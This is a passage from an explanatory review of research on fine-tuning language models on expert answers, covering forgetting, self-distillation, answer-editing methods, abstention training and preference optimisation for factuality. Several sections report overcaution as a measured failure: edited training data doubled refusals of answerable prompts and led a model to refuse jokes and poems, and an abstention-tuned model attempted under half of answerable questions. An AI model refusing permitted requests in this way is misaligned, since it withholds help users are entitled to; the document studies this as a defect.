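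When every training question about one attribute, such as university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less on the other attributes and on real questions from EntityQuestions. Dang and colleagues trained for three passes by default and say that 20 are enough to learn most of the unknown facts. Serious damage can therefore probably begin before a model has learned most of the new facts, which makes early stopping look less safe than it did with PaLM 2-S.

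A small number of unknown facts did more harm when no known facts of the same kind accompanied them. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with unknown ones, then either kept or deleted the remaining known questions about that attribute. Accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the known questions, although the number of unknown facts was the same. A narrow expert dataset could have this problem. If a model knows none of the genes behind a group of rare diseases, a few dozen expert answers naming those genes might do disproportionate harm.

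The researchers traced the damage to attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. After training on unknown facts, the person's name had less influence on the answer. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' blind guess, since a model that only learns which universities are common would rely little on the name. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on the real questions.

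Changing the order of the data is an easier remedy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy was lower when the same data was in random order. Even making the last 5% known facts helped considerably, and the benefit extended to attributes that the added facts did not cover.

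### The damage as forgetting

Neural networks often get worse at an old task when they learn a new one. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues treat the loss of known facts as a case of this forgetting and try remedies developed for it. They rebuilt the earlier experiment, mainly with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and testing on other HighlyKnown facts.

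Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model learned the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

Their main remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier version of the model acts as its own teacher. A more familiar remedy, mixing old training data back in, is often impractical because developers may not have that data, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on all the facts with a penalty for departing from that copy's predictions. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss for one example is

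$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The added term resembles the KL penalty in preference optimisation, but it applies to the training answers instead of answers that the model samples. The teacher also lacks the new facts, but it serves to keep the rest of the distribution in place while the cloning term raises the probability of the new answer.

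The researchers also tried training only some of the model's layers. This type of model alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts. The table compares these approaches with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to a frozen model.

| | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
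|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning on known facts only | n/a | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of already known facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Other penalties on parameter changes did no better than LoRA. When training changed only the attention layers, the model learned to answer the questions but picked up almost none of the new facts. Training only those layers suits a developer who wants the model to answer in the expert's manner but does not need it to learn the expert's facts.

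Freezing layers has to be tested on each model. With Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention weight. Self-distillation transferred more easily, limiting forgetting on both models to 2 or 3 points, compared with 11 or 12 under standard fine-tuning.

Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts dropped from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation held it at about 58%. These insecurely held facts made the best training examples for PaLM 2-S, but they are also easy to lose. Training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 15% to 5% or less, which was lower than when the training set also contained unknown facts.

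### Instruction tuning on Alpaca

Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca training set. Alpaca's answers were written by a model rather than an expert, but they are closer in form to an expert's answers than a single place name is. After four passes through the data, another model judged the responses against the dataset's reference answers. The factual test came after the fifth pass and used only facts that the base model had known well.

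| | Share of comparisons won | Known facts correct | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

The paper emphasises a larger loss under standard fine-tuning, of 7.4 points from a peak of 86.9%. Standard fine-tuning reached that peak after three passes, so stopping then would have preserved the facts at least as well as either remedy. However, a developer would have needed factual test questions to know when to stop.

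The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss of 2.6 points is about six questions. The comparison scores are based on 200 instructions and vary by a point or two between runs, so they do not show that self-distillation improved the responses. The experiment is some evidence that forgetting occurs in ordinary instruction tuning, but the amount is uncertain.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the forgetting. The first is that the model copies answering behaviour (the guessing argument), which predicts similar damage whatever the new facts are about. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. In that case, the damage should be broad and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, which should concentrate the damage on old facts whose subjects the model represents similarly to those of the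 new facts.

To separate these predictions, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. The places had either name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them in every case.

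Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places the model already knew by almost 40 points, while training on a million identifiers lowered it by about 4. Limited capacity cannot easily explain the difference, because the number of new facts was the same. A general habit of answering cannot easily explain it either, because both sets rewarded an answer every time and contained the same kind of answers.

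The researchers then made the names gradually less realistic by replacing one or two pieces of each with fragments of identifiers. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. The loss is measured after training on 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
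|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The similarities existed in the model before any fine-tuning, so the forgetting did not create them. During training, the representations of known places also shifted about twice as far with name-like labels as with identifiers. Self-distillation kept the shift as small as with identifiers.

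A simple model of memory shows how interference could work. Suppose the network stores each subject as a vector $k$ and each answer as a vector $u$, and links them through a single matrix. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

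where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and angle brackets denote an inner product. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two place vectors. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" overtakes "Italy".

The formula fits the order of the results in the table, but it fits their size less convincingly. In the theory, forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one. If the similarities in the table measure that overlap, this product is at least 20 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers did less than half the damage. The similarity scores may include a component common to all text, which would exaggerate the overlap of the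 identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

### Lost facts and invented ones

The experiment is good evidence that training on new facts can erase or obscure old ones through interference between similar names. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the model copied a habit of making up answers, because such a habit might apply only to some questions. A model might learn to make up a country whenever a place has an odd identifier and still answer normally about Milan. Kang and colleagues' models learned a similar distinction, guessing on unfamiliar questions but not on familiar ones. The habit could also be stronger for names that look more like the new ones, which would produce the ordering in the table.

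Other results suggest that names are only part of the cause. Dang and colleagues varied the wording and meaning of their questions and found that the damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording was similar and by 6 to 7 when it was different, while meaning made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues used the same wording for names and identifiers, so shared wording cannot explain the difference they found, but it may also contribute to the damage. PaLM 2-S also lost accuracy on types of question missing from its training. The identifier test covered only countries, so it does not address that loss.

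Another limitation is the use of invented facts, which may behave differently from real ones. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using them for this reason. Real facts that are new to a model are often about subjects it has already learned something about. For example, a model may have learned a person's name but not where that person was born.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they do not count new false answers to questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before training. Gekhman and colleagues use a similar definition, and they do not separate facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but fails to produce. If a base model declines to name a minor painter's birthplace and its clone confidently names the wrong town, accuracy on previously known facts stays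 the same, although the clone is less reliable. Self-distillation can therefore preserve what a model knew without reducing its tendency to guess.

### From one-word answers to expert answers

Almost every training example in the controlled experiments asks for one fact, usually a name or a date. Physicians' answers in K-QA contain about eight statements on average, and a model may know only some of them. Each statement would then have to be assigned to one of the four categories, and exact matching could not be used to judge whether a free-text reply was correct. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to filter out unknown facts still needs testing on long answers.

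The earlier words in a long answer also help the model predict the later ones. A model might not name ARBs when asked directly about a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, but still give the word a high probability after "an ACE inhibitor or an". Learning the word in that position requires a smaller change to the parameters, so experiments with short questions may exaggerate the damage. Training for 50 passes is also far more than a typical warm start involves.

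Drugs in the same class often have similar names. The ACE inhibitors lisinopril, enalapril and ramipril, for example, all end in "-pril". If interference increases with the similarity between names, training a model on new facts about one of these drugs could damage what it knows about the others. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

The wording of expert answers may also cause damage. *MixSD* (2026) argues that answers written by people contain sequences to which the model assigns low probability, and that training it to imitate them disrupts its other abilities. The paper tests this on four training sets, including two of invented facts and one of real questions from SimpleQA. After standard fine-tuning on the smaller set of invented facts, Qwen3-8B's average score on five general tests fell from 72.2% to 46.1%. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 29.3% on grade-school mathematics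 problems, but only from 86.6% to 81.7% on coding. Training on short factual answers may have taught the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, which would hurt mathematics most.

*MixSD* builds each training answer from tokens that the base model generates with the new fact in its prompt and tokens that it generates without it. When the two kinds were equally likely at each position, Qwen3-8B learned 97% of the new facts and kept its average at 72.4%. But the average of the 1.7-billion-parameter version fell from 56.5% to 40.3%, compared with a fall to 14.3% under standard fine-tuning.

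Forgetting may also affect long answers differently from short ones. If the model has lost a fact, it answers a short question about that fact incorrectly. In a paragraph about blood-pressure treatment, it can leave out a drug it no longer remembers or make a general statement instead. The supported-claim rate might then stay the same while informativeness falls. Measuring both effects requires long training answers in which researchers control the share of claims the model already knows.

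## Matching expert answers to what the model knows

The guessing argument and the forgetting experiments both suggest that the problem comes from facts in the training answers that the base model does not know. A developer can keep the cloning loss and edit the answers so that the model never has to produce a fact it lacks. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge alignment. They count an answer as aligned when the base model knows every claim the answer depends on, apart from those the prompt supplies. This includes claims the answer never states. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to know that the form has three lines.

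The researchers compared four ways of editing the answers to 3,468 English prompts from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The people who wrote the original answers were not necessarily specialists. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model from Alibaba, on each edited set for five passes under the same settings.

### Four ways to edit an answer

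FLAME, a method from 2024, replaces the human answer when a prompt calls for factual knowledge. The base model reads a few similar solved examples and writes its own answer, which becomes the training target. Prompts that need no stored facts, such as a request to summarise a supplied text, keep the human answer. The method assumes that the model's own answers stay within what it knows, but base models also make things up, so the training set can include false claims. It also loses any facts that the model knew but did not happen to mention.

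UNIT<sub>cut</sub> starts from the human answer and removes the claims the model is least sure of. It comes from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. At each token of a claim, the method takes the base model's most probable alternatives, and a second model judges whether each one preserves the meaning, contradicts it or does neither. The token's score is

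$$\text{CCP}(t) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

and the uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its token scores. Suppose that after "an ACE inhibitor or an" the base model gives "ARB" a probability of 0.3, "angiotensin" 0.2 and a contradictory drug name 0.1. The score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Unlike the cloning loss, this measure does not count a synonym against the model.

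The method then drops the quarter of all claims with the highest uncertainty, and a language model writes a new answer from the rest. Because this cut-off is relative, the method drops a quarter of the claims whether the base model's knowledge covers nearly all of them or very few.

Becker and colleagues' Evidence Rewrite starts, like FLAME, with the base model's own answer. The base model expands that answer to about twice its length so enough material remains after the next step. GPT-4o-mini then splits the expanded answer into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia passages and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, it writes a refusal.

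Their other new method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and queries the base model about each claim in it. The four procedures therefore differ in whose answers the model learns to imitate.

| | Source of the claims | A claim stays if | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Base model | Always | Base model |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | Human answer | The model is fairly sure of it | Rewriting model |
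| Evidence Rewrite | Base model | Wikipedia supports it | GPT-4o-mini |
| Recall Rewrite | Human answer | The base model can recall it | Human answer, edited by GPT-5-mini |

### Recall Rewrite on one answer

GPT-5-mini first splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and simple inferences. These always stay. For each remaining claim it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each reply states the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Write $e_j$ for the number of replies to question $j$ that state the claim and $d_j$ for the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

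$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must draw out the claim, in case one of them gives the answer away. Up to two may draw out a contradiction, since a vague question can have several right answers.

An expert might answer the opening question about blood pressure like this: "Doctors usually start with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. They can add a calcium channel blocker. Never take an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together." The base model's replies might be as follows.

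| Claim | Questions that draw out the claim | Questions that draw out a contradiction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB | 5 | 0 | Known |
| A calcium channel blocker can be added | 3 | 2 | Known |
| Never take the first two together | 2 | 3 | Unknown |

The last claim meets the first condition but not the second, so GPT-5-mini deletes it with as few other changes as possible. The edited answer is accurate, but it no longer includes a warning that the K-QA physicians marked "Must Have". A developer could exempt safety warnings from this rule, but would then be training the model on the kind of fact the method is meant to exclude.

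In the real data, Qwen3-4B-Base could recall 79% of the claims that needed stored knowledge. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5. In 302 cases, GPT-5-mini classified what remained as too little and replaced the whole answer with a statement of insufficient information.

### Results on WildHalu and Biography

Becker and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of 500 prompts. The WildHalu prompts cover people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The Biography prompts request a person's biography. The checker uses Google Search to find evidence for WildHalu answers and Wikipedia for Biography answers. Claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes do not count.

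| | WildHalu: rate | Supported claims | Refusals | Biography: rate | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite, no expansion | 79.2% | 6,344 | 4 | 37.8% | 2,453 | 14 |
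| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did slightly worse than the unedited answers on both sets, which suggests that what a model writes freely does not reliably reflect what it knows. Checking that writing against Wikipedia helped.

UNIT<sub>cut</sub> has the most attractive result in the table, although Recall Rewrite has the highest rates. Calculated from the rates and claim counts, the number of false claims on Biography falls from about 9,000 with the unedited answers to 6,100 with UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, while the number of supported claims hardly changes. Recall Rewrite reduces false claims to about 2,000 but loses half of the supported ones.

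Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a supported claim scores 1 point and a false one loses $c$ points, Recall Rewrite beats UNIT<sub>cut</sub> on Biography when $c$ is above about 0.6, and on WildHalu, where the model knows more of the subjects, when $c$ is above about 2.7.

Wu and colleagues had already tested UNIT<sub>cut</sub> on larger models, with long human answers to questions in fields such as biomedicine and finance. When they removed the unfamiliar claims from these answers, the share of true claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies rose from 50% to 71%. For Qwen2.5-14B it rose only from 50% to 54%, perhaps because fewer of the claims were unfamiliar to the stronger model. They trained for three passes, fewer than PaLM 2-S needed to reach its early-stopping point, so stopping early may protect less with long answers than with one-word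 ones.

Their results also show a loss of informativeness, which the claim counts for Qwen 3 4B don't measure. GPT-4o compared how informative each model's answers were with those of a baseline model, and was told to ignore whether the claims were true. Llama's score on biographies fell from 15.6% to 10.0% after the cut. Qwen2.5-14B's score also fell on biographies but rose on WildHalu.

### Changing only the share of known claims

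The four editing methods also change the length and wording of the answers and the number of refusals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unknown facts. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets from the Recall Rewrite data. All three had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the claims that required stored knowledge were all known in one set, half known in another and all unknown in the third.

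| Known claims in training | WildHalu: rate | Supported claims | Refusals | Biography: rate | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

This experiment tests long answers, which the studies of one-word answers did not, and it supports the view that unknown facts in the targets make a model less reliable. But a half-known set did no better than a wholly unknown one, so a developer who removes only some of the unknown claims may gain little. The experiment did not control for the number of claims per answer, which averaged 16.5 in the all-known set and 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two. It also covers only one model and one dataset.

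Every model saw 302 refusals in training, yet on Biography one model refused to write 214 biographies and another refused only 4. Refusal examples seem to work only if the other examples do not train the model to give answers beyond its knowledge.

### Whether the gain is mostly caution

A model can raise its supported-claim rate by declining hard questions without answering the rest more accurately, and Recall Rewrite declined half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues accept that their model is more conservative and that its higher score does not show better factual writing at equal coverage, but they argue that it declined the right people. The model trained on unedited answers attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that Recall Rewrite declined. In 224 of those attempts, fewer than 40% of its claims were true, and it was mostly right about only one person, the Brazilian president Lula.

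The refusals on WildHalu were less well placed. Eight of the 55 were about subjects on which at least 70% of the other model's claims were true. One was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. The other model made 21 claims about it, and the checker supported all of them.

Comparing refusals doesn't show whether the remaining answers improved. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that abstaining models can be compared fairly only at the same answer rate. The per-prompt figures from Becker and colleagues allow such a comparison for the 248 people whom both models described. Training on the unedited answers produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person (49% true), and Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true). So of the 20-point gain on Biography, roughly 12 points come from declining to describe the people the model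 knew least about, and about 8 from leaving out more false claims than true ones. By the same calculation, about 5 of the nearly 8 points gained on WildHalu come from the answers themselves.

Another run makes the Biography result look more fragile. When the researchers kept only 100 refusals in the Recall Rewrite training set, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported-claim rate fell to 43.9%, just below UNIT<sub>cut</sub>'s rate. The rate on WildHalu stayed at 82.8%.

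UnknownBench, which pairs answerable prompts with unanswerable ones, tests more directly whether models refuse the right prompts. Becker and colleagues report precision and recall. Because each test has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, we can also use those figures to calculate the share of answerable prompts that each model refused.

| | Unanswerable refused: unedited | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: unedited | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
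|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| Real questions with invented nouns | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

False refusals roughly doubled on every test. The share of all prompts the model handled correctly fell by about 2 points on the false-premise test and rose by about 4 and 3 points on the other two. Most of the change is therefore extra caution, and the model improved only slightly at telling prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer.

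*DeclineCraft* (2026) found the same pattern in other models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. It tested them on 1,000 questions for which the model can draw on both retrieved documents and its own knowledge. One 3-billion-parameter model, Trust-Align, correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% before fine-tuning, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. When it did attempt a question, it was about as accurate as before (52% against 50%). Trust-Align was designed for a different setting, so the test may exaggerate how often it abstains on answerable questions.

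### What an edited answer keeps

An expert's answer contains facts, and it also reflects choices about which facts matter, how to order them and how to word them. Recall Rewrite removes some of the facts and leaves most of the rest of the answer unchanged. The typical edited answer kept 97% of its characters, and about a third of the answers that did not become refusals lost no claims.

The deleted facts are often true. One human answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% every time it was asked, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the editor removed the 85% figure. In another answer, which said that a groundhog eats a pound of vegetation a day, the editor changed the amount to "a modest amount". A model trained on such edits makes fewer mistakes about numbers, but it also learns to be vague where the expert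 was precise.

Removing facts the model doesn't know from an expert's answer can leave a judgement without its justification. If a physician recommends one drug over another because of a trial the model has never seen, the edited answer may keep the recommendation but omit the trial. The model then learns to recommend without giving a reason. The facts a model lacks are also likely to include the specialist details that a developer pays an expert to provide. Becker and colleagues suggest supplying new facts through retrieval or further pretraining instead.

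Stricter editing can also discard useful material. The default rule keeps many claims that the base model recalls only some of the time, and Gekhman and colleagues found that facts like these made the best training examples. When the rule required two correct replies to each of three questions about a claim, the share of claims kept fell from 79% to 54%. The model then gave fewer supported claims on WildHalu, and the share of its claims that were supported did not rise.

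UNIT<sub>ref</sub>, the second method from Wu and colleagues, keeps the human answer whole and adds a closing section that lists the claims the base model is unsure about, so readers have some idea of what to check. If there are more than ten such claims, a statement that most of the answer is uncertain replaces the list.

The trained models learned to list many of the claims they were unsure of, but those lists poorly predicted which claims were false. Averaged over true and false claims, the models sorted about 50–55% correctly, where chance is 50%. Even the best cut-off on the uncertainty scores rarely gave more than 65%, so better training alone would not fix this. The method also does nothing to prevent the forgetting that new facts can cause, because the model still imitates the unfamiliar facts.

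### Adding "I don't know" to the training answers

Recall Rewrite produces refusals as a by-product of deletion, but other methods add them to the imitation set deliberately. *R-Tuning* (2023) had two versions. The main one kept the correct answer and added a statement of whether the model was sure, while the second used the "I don't know" relabelling described earlier. On test sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with the second version refused nearly every question, while models given ordinary fine-tuning seldom refused. Because these test sets contained no answerable questions, they could not reveal false refusals, which became the main concern of later work.

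*GRAIT* (2025) explains how wrongful refusals arise. A training step that makes "I don't know" more likely for one question also makes it more likely for similar questions the model could answer. The method uses gradients to estimate each example's effect on errors and on wrongful refusals, and it prefers examples that reduce errors without causing many such refusals. For the same reason, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its training set from the model's internal signs of belief.

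How well a model learns to refuse questions it would answer wrongly depends on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, mixed with 1,000 they had answered correctly. When the wrong answers had little connection to what the model knew about the subject, a LLaMA model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they drew on real knowledge of the subject, it refused only 33%, because such errors look much like correct recall inside the network.

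Recall Rewrite creates this difficult kind of refusal. When a user asked where a line of lyrics came from, the base model named the same wrong song in all ten replies, so the editor replaced the correct human answer with a refusal. Comparing the replies with the human answer revealed the mistake, but the model may have had no internal signal of uncertainty to associate with the refusal.

Learned abstention also transfers poorly. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods and found that the skill was hard to carry over to other subjects. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.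 A set of expert answers whose refusals cover only heart drugs might therefore do little to teach a model to abstain on questions about skin conditions.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) applies the idea to individual parts of an answer. It splits the base model's attempts into fragments, then deletes the doubtful ones or marks them "Unsure". One model trained this way on four datasets reached 87% correctness, which the paper reports as a 36% increase over standard fine-tuning, although the answers were less complete. The training text comes from the model rather than from an expert, so HALT, like FLAME, loses anything an expert would have added.

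*Abstain-R1* (2026) follows the order Schulman and Goldberg proposed. It first trains a small Qwen model to imitate examples of abstention with reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* instead recommends training the model normally and adding a separate confidence estimator, because each model trained to abstain is tied to one answer rate. A developer can change the estimator's threshold later, so a hospital and a quiz site could use the same model with different thresholds.

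### Cost and the rewriting model

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in fees for GPT-5-mini, or about 1.3 cents per answer, mostly for writing the probing questions. A million answers would cost nearly $13,000. The base model also has to answer five questions twice each for every claim that needs stored knowledge, which came to about 400,000 replies here. A developer must repeat the whole process for each new base model. For a small expert set, the fees are trivial compared with the $130 or so per answer that K Health's physicians cost.

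The dependence on GPT-5-mini is a more serious limitation, because GPT-5-mini splits the answers, writes the questions, grades the replies and edits the text. Becker and colleagues examined its mistakes. For about 19% of the deleted claims, no reply contradicted the claim, but the grader had accepted too few replies as stating it. One claim was that Warsaw became Poland-Lithuania's capital in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten replies, but it named the wrong city in response to three questions, so the claim was deleted. A nearly identical claim in the same set was kept because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

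In 114 of the 302 refusals, the editor had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge, and in seven it had removed none. More than half of the 114 involved answers containing code. The training set also included a refusal to tell a joke. The unnecessary refusals carried over to a separate test of following instructions, where the trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. Forbidding the editor to refuse when it has deleted nothing would prevent only the seven clearest cases.

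Specialist answers would be harder for the rewriting model to handle. It would have to identify when two medical phrases mean the same thing and detect when deleting one claim makes another misleading. Becker and colleagues suggest using several rewriting models or human audits to catch such errors. Physicians would have to audit the medical answers, which would bring back part of the cost of writing them.

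## What preference optimisation corrects and what it inherits

However carefully a developer edits the expert answers, cloning only shows the model what it should write. Preference optimisation also shows it what it should not write. Let $g = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-probability changes in the DPO loss. One training step then moves the parameters in the direction

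$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer, as cloning does. The second term is subtracted, so it lowers the probability of the rejected answer. If the rejected answer is a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital, training directly makes that sentence less likely.

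However, each preference pair penalises only one false answer. In the example of the painter and the four possible towns, rejecting one wrong town can shift its probability to the other two wrong towns. The model becomes less likely to guess the birthplaces of new painters only if the preferred answers abstain or leave out the birthplace.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs without human judges. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a Llama model, split the answers into claims and gave each answer a truthfulness score. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, they marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced up to about 13,000 pairs for biographies and a similar number for questions about medical conditions.

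One of the two scoring methods tried was FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, had the base model answer it 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as the score. The second method needs no reference text, but it gives a high score to any misconception the model repeats consistently.

On both tasks, only training on the pairs scored against Wikipedia produced more correct claims and fewer false ones than imitation alone. Training on the pairs scored by confidence came close to this result. Tian and colleagues report error rates 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than those of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's general assistant of the same size. Part of that difference may come from tuning for a single task. Because the imitation stage used the model's own answers, the experiment does not show how well preference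 optimisation corrects a model cloned from expert answers.

### Judges who prefer long answers

Most preference data rewards general helpfulness, and judges of helpfulness tend to like detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured the effect by training a behaviour-cloned Llama-2 70B with DPO on pairs chosen for how well the answers followed instructions. The model's answers to general prompts became 64% longer and its biographies 22% longer. The average biography gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones.

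In this experiment, the cloned model itself scored the answers, using a five-point scale that rewards completeness. Training on human preferences may have a similar effect. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained partly on human judgements, made 23.4 correct and 43.6 false claims per biography. The base model, prompted with five examples, made 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims. Llama-2-Chat also went through an imitation stage, so the preference data may not explain the whole increase.

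Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, found the same pattern in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google that they had first trained on conversations written mostly by other models. General preference data alone lowered the share of supported claims from 77.4% to 69.9%. Their main score nevertheless rose from 61.7 to 68.9, and they concluded that the data had improved factuality. The score combines precision $P$, the share of claims that are supported, with recall $R$, which measures how close the answer comes to 100 claims:

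$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

FactAlign also uses this score to label training answers, treating an answer as good if its $F_1$ is above 0.75. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its $F_1$ is exactly 0.75 and it fails. An answer with 165 claims, 65 of them false, has a recall of 1 and passes. A developer who uses this threshold therefore trains the model to write long answers, with limited protection against errors.

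On test prompts that asked for as much detail as possible, the Gemma model made 135 claims per answer after three rounds of training, up from 67, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. By these averages, false claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer. Llama 3 8B already wrote long answers, and its false claims fell from about 34 to 29 while its total number of claims rose slightly.

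FactAlign also labels individual sentences, treating a sentence as good only if all its claims are supported. A single label for an answer with 100 claims cannot show the model which ones were wrong. FactAlign can use sentence labels because its loss needs a good or bad label for each piece of text, not a comparison between two. In a single round of training, adding the sentence labels raised precision from 73.3% to 78.4%.

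### Correcting the labels

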